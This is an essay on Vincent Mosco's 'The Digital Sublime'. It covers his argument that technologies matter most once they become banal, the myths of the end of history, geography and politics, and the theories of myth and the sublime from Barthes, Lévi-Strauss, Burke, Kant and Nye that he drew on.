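# Vincent Mosco on technological myth and why technologies matter most once they become banal

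## Vincent Mosco and the argument of The Digital Sublime

Vincent Mosco (1948–2024) was a sociologist of communication who worked for most of his career in Canada. His field, the political economy of communication, is the study of who owns and controls media and communication systems and the power this gives them. In *The Digital Sublime* (2004), he examined the extravagant promises that enthusiasts made for computer networks in the 1990s and found that earlier generations had promised much the same for the telegraph and the radio. He concluded that a technology changes society most after people have stopped marvelling at it.

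Mosco grew up in New York's Little Italy, the son of working-class Italian immigrants. In *Vincent Mosco’s Critical-Humanist Political Economy of Communication*, his friend and co-editor Christian Fuchs traces his lifelong concern with class and labour to that childhood. Mosco took his doctorate in sociology at Harvard in 1975, with a dissertation on the regulation of American broadcasting. His supervisor, Daniel Bell, argued in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* that knowledge and services were displacing manufacturing at the centre of the economy. Much of Mosco's later work reads like an argument with Bell. He taught at several American universities, moved to Queen's University in Ontario in 1984, spent 1989 to 2003 at Carleton in Ottawa and then returned to Queen's. He also worked with communication workers' trade unions and wrote a standard textbook in his field.

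Mosco took an early interest in the promises made for new media. *Pushbutton Fantasies* (1982) was about videotex, a forerunner of the Internet that linked users to databases over the telephone network, as France's Minitel did. Mosco called it the "dominant fantasy" that videotex would let masses of people learn, shop, bank, work and play without leaving the living room. He responded by examining who ran the systems and who profited from them. He argued that some people would make money and gain control, while companies would get a new way to measure audiences in their homes and sell those audiences to advertisers. Both the fantasy and his response could have been written about the Internet twenty years later.

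By the time of *The Digital Sublime* he wanted to explain the believing as well as the owning. In *Critical Communication* (2025), the memoir he finished shortly before his death, the chapter "Building a Bridge to the Digital Sublime" comes straight after one called "Rethinking Political Economy". The bridge is presumably the one he had written about in 2005, between the culture of cyberspace and its political economy. ("Cyberspace" was the 1990s word for the world of networked computers, which people imagined as a separate place.)

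### The boom, the crash and the believers

In the second half of the 1990s, investors put large sums into dot-coms, companies that did business over the Internet, and into the telecommunications firms that carried the traffic, but the market fell in 2000. Mosco describes the losses in *From the myth of cyberspace to the political economy of computer communication* (2005), an article that covers some of the same ground as the book. Between 2000 and 2002, two makers of network equipment, Nortel and Lucent, lost 98 percent of their stock value and cut 148,000 jobs between them. WorldCom, once the second-largest telecommunications carrier in the United States, went bankrupt in July 2002 with $107 billion in assets, the largest bankruptcy in the country's history up to then. Companies had laid so much fibre-optic cable that 95 percent of its capacity was unused.

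Losses on that scale did not end the faith that had helped cause them, as Mosco noted in *From Here to Banality* (2002), a conference paper that contains much of the later book in outline. "People still believe", he wrote, and pointed to the December 2002 issue of *Wired*, a magazine optimistic about digital technology. It had a cover story on technology and religion and a feature by its editor-at-large, Kevin Kelly, titled "God is the Machine". In the book Mosco extended the point to investors. In his view, those who kept bidding up dot-com shares after the crash had begun did so because they believed cyberspace was opening up a new world, not because they were wilfully ignorant of economics.

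This is plausible, but Mosco also provides evidence for another explanation, that investors could have gone wrong by trusting inflated figures, without believing any myth. WorldCom had spread the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and government reports repeated it. By October 2002 the company faced charges of $7.4 billion in accounting irregularities. Other firms inflated their forecasts of demand, and insiders sold their shares before the collapse.

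Myth better explains the people whose job was to check the numbers. Mosco blames the glut of cable on an "almost religiously driven" conviction that the market would regulate the industry better than the state could. Bill Gates had promised "friction-free capitalism", and Congress had loosened the rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Liberals had their own version of the faith, which Mosco sums up as "if you build it, they will come". A Commerce Department report of September 2002 found that almost all American families could get a high-speed connection, but many saw no reason to pay extra for one. The journalist Michael Lewis, whom Mosco also quotes, argued that autumn that the money wasn't wasted because people would soon need the surplus capacity.

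### Three endings

The book's central myths are all about the end of something, a fashionable theme at the time. Mosco went through the titles that Harvard's library had received between 1998 and October 2002 and found authors proclaiming the end of baseball, homework, privacy, time (six books) and the world (eight), among other things. He calls such stories myths because they help people make sense of their lives, whether or not they are true.

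The best-known proponent of the end of history is the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. In Mosco's paraphrase, Fukuyama sees liberal democracy and new media as the last stage of an evolution that has run through tribal, feudal, communist and fascist government. A reader of Fukuyama might want more about democracy and less about media in this paraphrase. Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of the Media Lab at MIT, fits the description more easily. In *Being Digital* (1995), he told readers that the world of atoms was giving way to a world of bits and that they should learn to live in it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further and expected people to escape death by moving their minds into software. In *Vincent Mosco (2004) The Digital Sublime*, Bernadette Wegenstein also includes Bell, Mosco's old supervisor, among the end-of-history thinkers she lists from Mosco's book.

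Mosco's reply is largely historical. At a banquet in New York in 1868, the toastmaster credited Samuel Morse's telegraph with having "annihilated both space and time". The president of General Electric expected radio to bring perpetual peace. Around 1970, cable television enthusiasts were already calling for a national "electronic highway system". Each wave of enthusiasts had forgotten the one before, and Mosco thought the forgetting was almost wilful. This history doesn't refute Negroponte, who could be right where the telegraph's enthusiasts were wrong, but it removes his grounds for treating the past as irrelevant. He therefore needs to give some reason why this time is different.

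In the 2005 article, Mosco also replied with an argument from political economy. He argued that digitization, which translates words, sounds and pictures into a common code, developed together with commodification, which turns things into goods for sale. Early commercial television did this crudely, sending everyone the same programmes and charging advertisers per thousand viewers. Cable companies could charge by the month, and digital cable companies by the programme. Digital systems also record who bought what, and companies can sell those records to advertisers. Mosco therefore saw digitization as giving an old trade better instruments, rather than starting the new epoch that Negroponte saw. He called it far more banal than the end of history and added that "there is considerable power in this banality".

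The idea of the end of geography is associated above all with Frances Cairncross, a British journalist whose book *The Death of Distance* (1997) gave it its slogan. She argued that cyberspace lets people experience being anywhere, whenever they choose. The management writer Kenichi Ohmae had already declared the world "borderless". William Mitchell, who wrote about cities, said that the Net "negates geometry". The 2002 paper includes Mitchell among the believers, although Wegenstein thought that Mosco used him against Cairncross in *The Digital Sublime*.

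Mosco answers the claim that digital technology would end geography by showing that location still mattered. The industry that was supposed to abolish it had its own "magic places", Silicon Valley in California and Silicon Alley in New York. The cable glut was in long-distance lines, while people still lacked a fast connection over the last stretch to their homes. Even web addresses were tied to geography. ICANN, the private body that manages them, faced a political dispute when Palestine asked for its own national suffix. When ICANN met in Shanghai in 2002, critics saw the location as a way to keep out activists who couldn't afford the trip, and Mosco jokingly wondered whether this was what the end of geography meant. Sean Cubitt (2004), in his review *The Digital Sublime*, makes the point about physical distance more simply by noting that Amazon still has to use FedEx.

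The idea of the end of politics came from a circle around the Progress and Freedom Foundation, an American think tank. Its members included the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler, the technology writer George Gilder and George Keyworth, who had been Ronald Reagan's science adviser. They claimed not only that citizens would vote by computer, but that power itself was passing from institutions to networks, which they saw as loose systems that draw their strength from flexibility and mutual dependence rather than territory. They thought nation-states would have to obey the new laws of these networks or die out. They even expected computer-guided missile defence to end the old fear of attack.

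Mosco answers that the Internet is "a deeply political place", and again uses ICANN as his example. Its members had elected some of its directors, and one of them, a dissident named Auerbach, had to go to court to see the organisation's financial records. The judge ruled in his favour, and in 2002 ICANN abolished elected directors. Mosco also points to early radio, whose owners thought they could do without government until they began taking one another's frequencies and asked for regulation. Gilder had predicted that a company called Global Crossing would dominate telecommunications in the new century. It reached a value of $30 billion, but by its collapse in January 2002 its shares had lost 99 percent of their value.

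Events challenged the myths more harshly while Mosco was writing. His last chapter is about the World Trade Center, which he calls the "first genuinely utopian space of the information age". The Rockefellers and their allies cleared a thriving district of small businesses to build it as a hub for global finance, and according to Cubitt the towers never made commercial sense. After the attacks of September 2001 and the wars that followed, Mosco wrote that "time, space and power", which correspond to the three myths, "have returned with a vengeance".

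Most of the people Mosco discusses here wrote bestsellers and spoke at conferences. IFTF's *The Digital Sublime*, a review on the blog of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting group, objected to this focus. It argued that hundreds of millions of users kept the myth of cyberspace alive because it helped them make sense of going online, and that Cairncross and Mitchell merely gave them material. The objection is fair, because Mosco shows convincingly what prominent people said but mostly infers from the stock market how many others believed it, and how firmly.

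### The argument in outline

Without the particular prophets, the book's argument comes down to three steps.

1. New technologies attract myths. People greet each one with stories of peace, democracy and a clean break with the past.
2. The awe fades. The technology becomes an ordinary part of life, and the stories move on to whatever comes next.
3. The technology's social importance comes afterwards. Technologies become important forces for social and economic change, Mosco writes, when they "cease to be sublime icons of mythology and enter the prosaic world of banality".

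"Sublime" here means the mixture of awe and fear that people feel before something overwhelming, and "banality" means the state of a technology so familiar that nobody wonders at it. The third step, called the banality thesis here, makes the book more than a collection of failed predictions. Mosco's model for it is electricity, which he thinks became most powerful once it had withdrawn "into the woodwork".

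The third claim also needs a different kind of evidence from the other two. Old speeches and magazines can show what people said about the telegraph and when they stopped saying it, but not when the telegraph had its largest effects. A reader could accept the first two claims and still doubt the third, and the dot-com years give some reason to. By Mosco's own account, the myth of cyberspace contributed to the rewriting of American telecommunications law and to the investment of billions of dollars in unused cable while awe at the technology was at its height.

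The second step held up well in his later work. By 2017, he found the old promises in the singularity, the expected merging of people with machines, which has a chapter in that year's *Becoming Digital*. The blog post *Mosco and Myth* (2021) quotes his summary of the story it tells, that digital technology is "powerful, benign, and irresistible". Kurzweil was already making that claim in 1999.

Mosco's readers disagreed about whether computers had reached the third step by 2004. Wegenstein took him to mean that they had, and that the computer became banal, and therefore important, around the millennium. But in a passage quoted by IFTF's reviewer, Mosco says more cautiously that computers "may well withdraw" into the objects around us, as electricity did, and that nobody is likely to know for fifty years or so. The reviewer thought fifty years much too long, and complained that Mosco spent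 so little of the book asking what a banal cyberspace would do, after saying that technologies matter most once they are banal.

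## Myth: what Mosco takes from Barthes and Lévi-Strauss

Mosco's argument begins with the claim that new technologies attract myths, which depends on what a myth is. In everyday English, a myth is a false belief. Mosco's 2002 paper uses the word more broadly, describing myths as "living transcendent stories that help us to cope with life's contradictions". His suspicion of myth comes mainly from the French critic Roland Barthes, the part about contradictions from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, and the word "living" apparently from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

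### Barthes and the soldier on the magazine cover

Barthes ended *Mythologies* (1957), a collection of short pieces on French popular culture, with a long essay, "Myth Today", on how myths work. He begins with the ordinary sign, which has three terms. When a man gives someone roses to show his passion, the roses are the signifier, the passion is the signified, and the sign is the two together, roses that mean passion. In a myth, a whole sign like this becomes the signifier in a second sign, with a new signified.

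Barthes's main example is a cover of the magazine *Paris-Match* on which a young Black soldier in French uniform is saluting, his eyes raised, probably towards the flag. At the first level, the picture means only that a Black soldier is giving the French salute. At the second level, it means that France is a great empire, that all its sons serve it faithfully whatever their colour, and that this young man's zeal is the best answer to anyone who complains of colonialism.

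For the myth to work, readers must ignore most of the soldier's life before the photograph. But they can't forget him altogether, because a real person's salute makes the empire look like a plain fact. Barthes compares this to an alibi, since anyone who objects to the politics of the cover finds only a soldier saluting.

For Barthes, the principle of myth is that it "transforms history into nature". People conquered and governed the French empire, and they could have acted differently, but a reader of the magazine sees the empire as something that simply exists. He also thought that this impression survives correction. The newspaper *France-Soir* once announced a fall in vegetable prices in huge type, and readers gave the government the credit. Two lines below, in small type, the paper added that the season was helping. Barthes judged that this hardly mattered, since people take in a myth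 at a glance and the explanation comes too late. Mosco's investors behaved as this view would predict when they kept buying after the crash had begun.

Barthes therefore calls myth "depoliticized speech". By politics he means all the relations through which people make their world, not only parties and elections. Someone who speaks this way may often mention the empire, but never as something people made. Wegenstein quotes Mosco's version of the idea, that myths "purify social relations by eliminating the tensions and conflicts" of political life. The idea fits talk about technology well. Someone who calls the spread of computers inevitable may openly discuss the companies that sell them, but no longer treats what those companies do as a choice.

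Barthes also lists the devices that keep such speech convincing, beginning with "inoculation". Defenders of an institution admit a small, accidental fault in it so that the public overlooks a fundamental one. Like a vaccine, the admission protects the institution against a general revolt. The idea is clever but easy to abuse, because an honest admission looks exactly like a tactical one.

### Lévi-Strauss and the need for a story

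In *The Structural Study of Myth* (1955), Lévi-Strauss analyzed traditional stories, such as the Greek tale of Oedipus and the origin myths of the Pueblo peoples of North America. He broke each myth into the shortest possible sentences, wrote each sentence on a card and sorted the cards into columns of events that had something in common.

Lévi-Strauss sorts the Oedipus story into four columns. The first holds events in which people make too much of blood ties, as when Oedipus marries his mother, and the second holds events in which they make too little of them, as when he kills his father. In the third, heroes kill monsters. The monsters belong to the earth, so Lévi-Strauss takes this as a denial that human beings came from it. The fourth contains names that hint at trouble with walking, such as Oedipus, "swollen foot". People who emerge from the earth in myths often limp, so he takes these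 names as a sign that human beings did come from the earth.

Lévi-Strauss sees a problem behind the columns. The culture that told the story believed that humankind had sprung from the earth, but its members knew that each of them came from a man and a woman. Nobody could reconcile the two. The storytellers instead put this puzzle next to a familiar conflict from family life, too much closeness against too little, so that both seemed to have the same structure, which made the belief easier to live with.

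Lévi-Strauss concludes that the purpose of myth is "to provide a logical model capable of overcoming a ...". He adds that this is impossible if the contradiction is real, so people keep producing slightly different versions of the myth until the impulse behind them runs out. This might explain why enthusiasts told much the same story about the telegraph, radio and cable television. Mosco attributes this repetition to amnesia, but people who remembered the telegraph could still have wanted the story.

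Mosco takes a single remark from MacIntyre, which IFTF's reviewer quotes from Mosco's book: myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead". People still use a living myth to make sense of things, and calling a story a myth in this sense leaves open whether it is true. Barthes would have agreed that truth doesn't decide whether something is a myth, since he wrote that wine is objectively good and that its goodness is also a myth.

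However, the two French theories lead to quite different attitudes toward myth. Barthes considers unmasking myths a political act, and accepts that a critic who takes apart the Tour de France or good French wine loses the company of everyone who enjoys them. Lévi-Strauss sees nothing to unmask, because he considers mythical thinking as rigorous as modern science. He compares the two to axes of stone and steel, equally well made from different materials. A follower of Barthes will ask whose interests a myth serves, while a follower of Lévi-Strauss will ask what problem its tellers can't solve. If that problem is what matters, exposing the myth won't achieve much, because people will soon need another story.

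Mosco wanted both to criticize myths as ideology and to explain their appeal. Fuchs reads *The Digital Sublime* as a critique of ideology, and the book does describe myths as "seductive tales containing promises unfulfilled or even unfulfillable". Cubitt learned from the same book that the myths of cyberspace satisfy cravings "other than rational ones". Mosco closes the 2002 paper with the novelist Salman Rushdie's interpretation of *The Wizard of Oz*. Dorothy's dog opens a curtain, and the great Wizard turns out to be an ordinary man from Kansas with a special-effects machine. Mosco calls such debunking "child's play". He thinks it is harder, and more important, to live without any magic afterwards. He takes little of Lévi-Strauss's method. The paper doesn't sort the elements of a myth into columns, as Lévi-Strauss did with Oedipus, and its phrase "life's contradictions" is much looser than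 anything in that analysis.

### A letter to the Speaker of the House

The paper's most detailed example is an open letter from Nicholas Negroponte to Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, published in *Wired* in May 1995. Negroponte thanks Gingrich for supporting the digital age. He says the move from atoms to bits may be "a 10.5 on the Richter scale of social change" and calls the Tofflers "dandy advisers". He then asks for cooperation between the parties, if only to "help (read: force) other nations to deregulate and privatize their telecommunications".

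Mosco reads this as religious language, in which the passage from atoms to bits is the article of faith that opens the prayer, the Tofflers are fellow prophets, Gingrich is an evangelist, and regulation and public control are a two-headed monster standing between the hero and the promised land. He quotes the line about the Richter scale without comment, although it would have suited Barthes even better. Comparing the privatization of telephone companies to an earthquake makes a government decision, from which some people gain and others lose, look like a natural event that nobody can vote on.

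Mosco is more interested in the words "(read: force)". Negroponte proposes to compel other countries to accept technologies that are meant to set people free. Mosco argues that this contradiction strengthens the myth, because believers who are certain of where they are going dismiss such anomalies as distractions. This resembles Lévi-Strauss's account of myth, except that the tellers of the Oedipus story laboured over their contradiction, while Negroponte dismisses his with a joke.

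The letter supports Mosco on telecommunications, but the rest of it suggests that Negroponte hardly expected politics to end. In a long extract in Elon University's database of early predictions about the Internet, he asks Congress for a new law, a "Bill of Writes", under which nobody could obtain copyright without depositing a digital version of the work at the Library of Congress. "Force us to find solutions", he tells Gingrich. He admits that the information age is "in a bit of a mess" over who may have access to what, and he expects the country to spend 20 to 50 years working out laws on digital property. A suspicious reader could call that admission inoculation, but Negroponte makes it because he wants Congress to start clearing up the mess. Mosco mentions the library and goes straight on to telecommunications.

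Mosco uses the letter to illustrate what he calls the myth of the market, the belief that computer networks would leave governments with nothing to regulate. He pairs it with the liberals' belief that "if you build it, they will come". In his view, both became part of communication policy, though the myth of the market became dominant. He blames deregulation for the inflated forecasts and false accounts of the boom. He reports that by the end of 2002, stock markets had fallen about 40 percent overall, communication shares had fallen much further, and the United States alone had lost 500,000 telecommunications jobs.

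These figures show the size of the crash but not how much of it was due to myth, since a fall in the whole market has many causes. Companies that stood to profit from deregulation also had good reason to lobby for it, whether or not anyone in Washington believed the myth.

Mosco has better evidence that people were slow to give up the stories. In the middle of the collapse, a left-wing think tank published a report calling for lighter regulation of telephone companies so that they would build broadband networks faster. An AT&T executive, however, had decided that "build it and they will come" had been a disaster for the industry, and he doubted that anyone would try it again. He was too pessimistic. Most American homes did take up broadband in the following years, though too late to help people who had lost their jobs by 2002. This fits MacIntyre's remark rather well, because the story was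 alive even when its forecast was wrong, and a correct forecast would not have changed it.

### The singularity and artificial general intelligence

In 2002 Mosco interpreted Kurzweil's hope of escaping death in software as a biological version of the end of history. Kurzweil complained that people had always depended on the "longevity of our hardware", meaning the body, which he described, quoting Yeats, as "a tattered coat upon a stick".

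In chapter 4 of *Becoming Digital* (2017), Mosco treats the singularity as a myth in its own right. In a passage that *Mosco and Myth* quotes, he describes its believers as convinced that "it is our fate to take the next evolutionary leap". The belief addresses an old contradiction, as Lévi-Strauss thought myths did, because people can imagine their minds going on for ever but know their bodies will die. It also presents history as nature, which is how Barthes thought myth worked. The language of fate and evolution makes products that companies have chosen to develop look like the next stage of natural history.

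The chapter pairs the singularity with the belief that lifeless things can come alive, such as a tattoo that registers emotions or an implanted chip that opens locks. Mosco likens these objects to tribal totems. *Shadow of the Golem in Silicon Valley*, an online IAI essay that matches one of the chapter's passages almost word for word, describes both beliefs as masking serious social problems. The chapter's examples of such problems include content moderators who sued Microsoft over the trauma of watching violent images, and a Lyft driver who kept picking up passengers after her contractions had started.

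In a more recent study, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies a similar analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. He examined statements and documents from leading figures in the field and argues that they sustain "deep hype", promises of a transformed civilisation set so far in the future that hardly anyone can check them now. Ordinary hype gives investors only a short time before disappointment sets in, but deep hype extends that time because so much remains uncertain, including what AGI is, when it will arrive and who would govern it.

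Belsunces Gonçalves's counterpart to Mosco's myths is the "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined future that comes out of science and technology. People don't recognise these futures as fictions because they carry the authority of science. Barthes's reader takes a myth for a fact in a very similar way. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, these visions make regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the proper guardians of humanity's future, much as Negroponte's letter did for telecommunications.

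The two differ over what keeps the stories going. Belsunces Gonçalves mainly credits venture capital, which profits from uncertainty, and says less about any need that the stories meet. His argument fits claims about the distant future of civilisation, which nobody can yet check, better than forecasts of what AI systems will do next year, which people can soon check. If he is right about the distant promises, they could persist even after a technology becomes familiar, which is when the stories move on in the pattern Mosco describes.

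### Objections to the concept

Mosco doesn't always keep to his own definition. Late in the 2002 paper he suggests that it may be time to "move beyond myths" and base policy on what people actually need to communicate. That makes sense if myths are errors, but it is strange if they are how people cope with contradictions. The blog post *Mosco and Myth* points out the same slip in 2017, when Mosco writes that to say the telegraph would bring world peace "was to make a myth of communication technology". Here he uses myth to mean a false belief, not a socially significant story.

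One can defend Mosco by separating a story from the forecasts in it. The forecast that the telegraph would bring peace was wrong, but the story behind it, the hope that better communication will reconcile people, outlived it. Mosco mostly criticizes forecasts, and fairly, though he should have said whether he was attacking the forecasts or the stories. He also seems to have noticed the difficulty, because right after proposing to move beyond myths he says he isn't convinced that people can.

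Another criticism in the blog post is that Mosco's myths have no characters or plot. This wouldn't have troubled Barthes, who found myths in photographs and headlines. It is a bigger problem for Mosco's use of Lévi-Strauss, who held that a myth's substance lies in the story it tells. The prayer, prophets and monster in Negroponte's letter do make a story of sorts, but it was Mosco who put them together.

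IFTF's complaint that Mosco studied famous authors and neglected users is stronger when applied to the definition of myth. The reviewer accepts MacIntyre's remark but uses it against Mosco, arguing that only users can keep a myth alive, as they did when they used this one to make waiting for a connection seem somewhat noble. Barthes supports the reviewer's point. He wrote that the reader of a myth, not its producer or critic, has to reveal its purpose, and he admitted that he had never managed a real study of where myths spread.

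This matters less for the policy myths. Negroponte was writing to the Speaker of the House, and a few hundred legislators, regulators and investors could have caused the harm alone, so it makes sense to study their favourite authors. But the claim that myths help people cope is about everyone, and bestsellers are weak evidence for it.

*Mosco and Myth* also criticises Mosco for collecting the past's hopes for technology and leaving out its fears. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* before there was an electric telegraph. Some Americans later feared that criminals would use the telegraph to wreck the whole economy, and military writers in the 1920s worried that modern industry was too complex to survive attack from the air. Mosco himself warns that big technology companies reduce people to numbers and goods for sale, and that there is "nothing one can do to guarantee an escape". Believers in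 the singularity had presented technology as powerful, benign and irresistible, and the post says that Mosco also makes it powerful and almost irresistible, but malign.

The resemblance is real, but it may not be much of a criticism. Lévi-Strauss counted Freud's theory of the Oedipus complex as one more version of the Oedipus myth, so he would have expected an interpreter to end up inside the story. Barthes suggested that the best weapon against a myth might be an artificial myth. By his standard, Mosco's warning also differs from Kurzweil's promise in an important way. Mosco names the companies responsible, and in the same book, as Fuchs reports, he proposes breaking up the monopolies and running information networks as public utilities. That restores the politics, although the line about escape works against it. The more serious fault is that Mosco collected so few nightmares that he can't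 say whether fear of a technology fades in the same way as hope.

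## The technological sublime and how it fades

Mosco collected few nightmares about technology, but the sublime, the other idea he borrowed, includes fear. Eighteenth-century philosophers found it in storms at sea and mountain ranges. American scholars later noticed that people had felt much the same about steamboats, bridges and dams, and Mosco applied the idea to computers. Whether it fits computers affects the second step of his argument, that the awe fades. People can keep making speeches about awe after the feeling has worn off, or stop making them without anyone having felt much.

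### Burke and Kant

The Irish writer Edmund Burke, in *A Philosophical Enquiry into the Origin of our Ideas* (1757), traced the sublime to terror. He argued that anything that suggests pain or danger can produce the sublime, which he thought was the strongest emotion the mind can feel. Danger that comes too close is simply terrible, but at a distance it can give what he called "delight". He distinguished this feeling, which accompanies the removal of pain or danger, from ordinary pleasure.

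Mosco describes the banal with Burke's phrase "stale unaffecting familiarity", which Burke wrote about novelty. Burke considered curiosity the most superficial of the emotions because it soon exhausts one object and moves on to another, but he also thought that nothing can move people strongly without some novelty. He thought usefulness was just as damaging to the sublime. He saw nothing sublime in a horse that pulls a plough, though he did in the biblical war horse whose neck is clothed with thunder. A machine that people use every day is both familiar and useful, so by Burke's reasoning it would not seem sublime. Burke therefore offers an explanation of why awe fades, though Mosco does not use him for that purpose.

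The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), located the sublime in the spectator's mind. Faced with something immense, the spectator tries to take it in through imagination and fails. But through reason he can think of infinity, and everything in nature is small compared with infinity, so he discovers a power in himself that nature can't match. Volcanoes and hurricanes have a similar effect, because he sees that he would be physically helpless against them but could still hold to his principles, even if it meant his death.

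For Kant, feeling the sublime requires safety, since a person who is really afraid runs away. It also requires some moral education. Kant repeats a story about a peasant from Savoy who called all lovers of snowy mountains fools, and he half agrees with the peasant about those who climb for the thrill. But nothing in his theory implies that the feeling fades with repetition, because if a mountain reminds people of their own reason once, it should be able to do so again.

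### When people build the object

Hooke (2024) argues in *A Principled Account of Artistic Sublimity in Kant's Critique of Judgment* that only raw nature produces Kant's pure sublime, and that works of art need a separate, "impure" kind. Machines are even harder to fit into Kant's account, because what overwhelms the spectator is itself a product of reason.

Americans enjoyed their machines before anyone had a theory of the experience. Perry Miller, the historian usually credited with the phrase "technological sublime", called the steamboat "chiefly a subject of ecstasy for its sheer majesty and might", especially as it blazed through swamps and forests at night. *American Technological Sublime*, a blog post named after David Nye's later book, quotes the passage.

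The literary critic Leo Marx was more suspicious. In *The Machine in the Garden* (1964), he wrote about the arrival of industry in a country whose people liked to imagine it as a garden. He used the phrase "rhetoric of the technological sublime" for the language of speeches and articles that praised progress. Mosco quotes his description of these hymns to progress rising "like froth on a tide of exuberant self-regard" and sweeping over every misgiving.

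In 1970, the communication scholars James Carey and John Quirk extended Marx's idea to electricity, calling it the "electrical sublime". They argued that enthusiasts who had seen the damage done by mechanical industry expected electricity to repair it and restore community and a clean countryside. On this account, disappointment with one technology can lead people to place their hopes in the next.

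Nye had been Marx's student, but in *American Technological Sublime* (1994) he was more interested in what people felt when they went to see technology. Unlike Kant's spectator, who might be alone with a mountain, the Americans Nye describes came in crowds, as tourists or for the Fourth of July, to see canals, railways, bridges and skyscrapers. What they saw strengthened their belief in national greatness. *An Unexpected Foray Into Awe* (2017), a blog post, quotes several of the book's main passages.

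Because people had built these things, awe at them was also admiration for human reason. But Nye adds that the technological sublime divides the people who understand and run the machines from everyone else. Fuchs quotes a later passage in which the same spectators feel omnipotent and fear that they are individually powerless. Kant's spectator recovers through their own reason after a mountain overwhelms their imagination, but a visitor whose imagination fails at a dam credits the engineer's reason.

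Nye also explains that the feeling is temporary because people associate machines with the future, rather than with eternity as they do mountains, and a faster machine can always come along. What impressed one generation soon looks ordinary to the next, which wants something larger.

Mosco's debt to Leo Marx is clearest in *The Two Marxes* (2013), an encyclopedia chapter that tries to bring together Karl Marx, for whom technology was dynamic but banal, and Leo, who studied its sublime side. The banality thesis could be said to start with Leo's subject and end with Karl's. Mosco credits Leo with treating the sublime as a genuine experience of transcendence rather than as false consciousness. That sounds more like Nye than like the Leo Marx who compared the rhetoric of the sublime to froth. Mosco wants both Leo's suspicion that grand language covers up conflicts and Nye's respect for what people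 felt, along with Nye's history of how that feeling faded.

### From the telegraph to cable television

The telegraph inspired awe and some fear. In Sojourners' *Has Technology Killed Our Capacity for Awe?*, Luke Fernandez and Susan Matt, who have written a history of Americans' feelings about technology, quote a Massachusetts minister who said of the 1858 Atlantic cable that God's agency was showing itself to an "awe-struck world". Three years earlier, parishioners in Alabama chopped down telegraph poles because their preacher blamed a drought on people who used God's lightning for human purposes.

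Mosco relies more on toasts. Besides the one to Morse in 1868, he quotes a British ambassador who called the telegraph "the nerve of international life" and expected it to promote peace. Mosco says this toast was given in 1858 in honour of an Edward Thornton. But Thornton was a British diplomat who became envoy in Washington only in the late 1860s, so he probably gave the toast himself, at the Morse banquet. If so, the grandest praise came more than twenty years after Morse opened his first line in 1844. Awe at the telegraph, or at least public praise for it, lasted quite a long time. Mosco says that the telegraph then faded into routine commerce, but he offers no testimony from people who had stopped marvelling at it.

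Mosco has such testimony for the telephone. Claude Fischer's *America Calling* (1992) draws on interviews with early users. Older people who had first seen telephones in the 1890s still described them "in tones suggesting awe", while people born only a few years later said things like "Telephones were no big deal". Mosco concludes that Americans no longer felt this awe after 1910. This is his best evidence, because it comes from ordinary users, whom he otherwise neglects. However, the older people apparently still felt or recalled their awe when interviewed long afterwards, while the younger ones, who grew up with telephones, never had it. That fits Nye's picture of one generation replacing another better than Burke's of a person growing tired of a thing.

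Enthusiasm for radio gave way to disillusionment rather than boredom. In the 1920s *The New Republic* praised it for dispensing with "political middlemen", and another magazine looked forward to a "University of the Air". One commentator thought radio would improve political speeches because speakers couldn't use gestures to put across weak ideas. By 1927 *The New Republic* was complaining that radio "turns to propaganda as easily as the aeroplane turns to bombing".

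Lee de Forest, who invented a vacuum tube essential to broadcasting, was angrier still. In 1946 he wrote to the National Association of Broadcasters, asking "What have you done with my child?" He objected to boogie-woogie and to advertising "spots", which he called stains.

Mosco blames the "forces of banality", meaning the military and corporate interests that pushed amateurs and educators off the air, and the advertisers who followed. De Forest's hopes failed because other people had made decisions he hated. That is different from getting used to radio, since people are rarely furious about something they have stopped noticing. Mosco uses "banality" for both, but the difference matters if familiarity alone is supposed to make a technology banal.

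De Forest shifted his hopes to television. As early as 1928, he had imagined weekly broadcasts from art galleries and talks on careful driving by "some earnest police traffic officer". Cable television prompted more promises. In *The Wired Nation* (1972), Ralph Lee Smith described a cable company in Henderson, North Carolina, that hired a high-school student to work in its control room. The student learned everything in three days, so the company hired five more. A Washington think tank recommended cable as a cure for the urban riots of the 1960s.

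Hardly anyone in the material on cable sounds awestruck, though. Smith wanted the government to commit to building a network, and he warned that "short term commercial considerations" would probably determine its form. Cable is good evidence that the promises recur, but weak evidence of how awe fades, because Mosco documents so little awe in the first place.

### Historical amnesia

Mosco thinks people forget one wave of promises before the next arrives because the rhetoric of technology is powerful enough to create "a widespread historical amnesia". His remedy is to recover the old promises and compare them with the new ones.

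Mosco's remedy is sensible, but the quotations in his paper cast doubt on his diagnosis. The president of the Radio Corporation of America compared radio to Gutenberg's press. An early book on television compared it to the electric light and the automobile, and Smith compared cable to the interstate highways. These writers and speakers all remembered earlier technologies that had succeeded and left out the promises that hadn't come true. People with something to sell have a reason to do this, and many in their audience would have been too young to correct them.

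The history was easy to find. Mosco takes several of his radio quotations from the article "Déjà Vu All Over Again", which *Wired* printed in May 1995, in the same issue as Negroponte's letter to Gingrich. Readers of the magazine most enthusiastic about the Internet could learn how similar hopes for radio had turned out and then read Negroponte's a couple of pages later. Many presumably read both and saw no reason to change their minds. Mosco also calls the forgetting "almost willful", which seems more accurate than calling it amnesia.

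### Can anyone see a network?

For Nye, the sublime depends on being physically present. First Things' *Technological Sublime* quotes him on the wind that makes people feel vulnerable on a long bridge, the locomotive that shook the ground, and the silence of a rocket's liftoff before the roar arrives. The size of the crowd adds to the effect, whereas someone who went online in 1995 usually sat alone at a desk.

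In 2016 Fernandez asked a mailing list of historians of computing whether people react to computers the way they had reacted to dams and the Apollo missions. The historian Barbara Hahn recommended an essay by Rowan Wilken that uses Kant's "mathematical sublime", the sublime of size rather than power. Kant called sublime whatever is "great beyond all comparison". A worldwide network might qualify because nobody can see the whole of it.

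Burke thought that obscurity makes things more terrible and that much of the fear fades once people's eyes adjust. He also thought that a lively description could stir stronger emotion than the best painting. A good writer could therefore make an invisible network sublime. The awe might last longer than awe at a dam, since there is nothing for the eyes to get used to.

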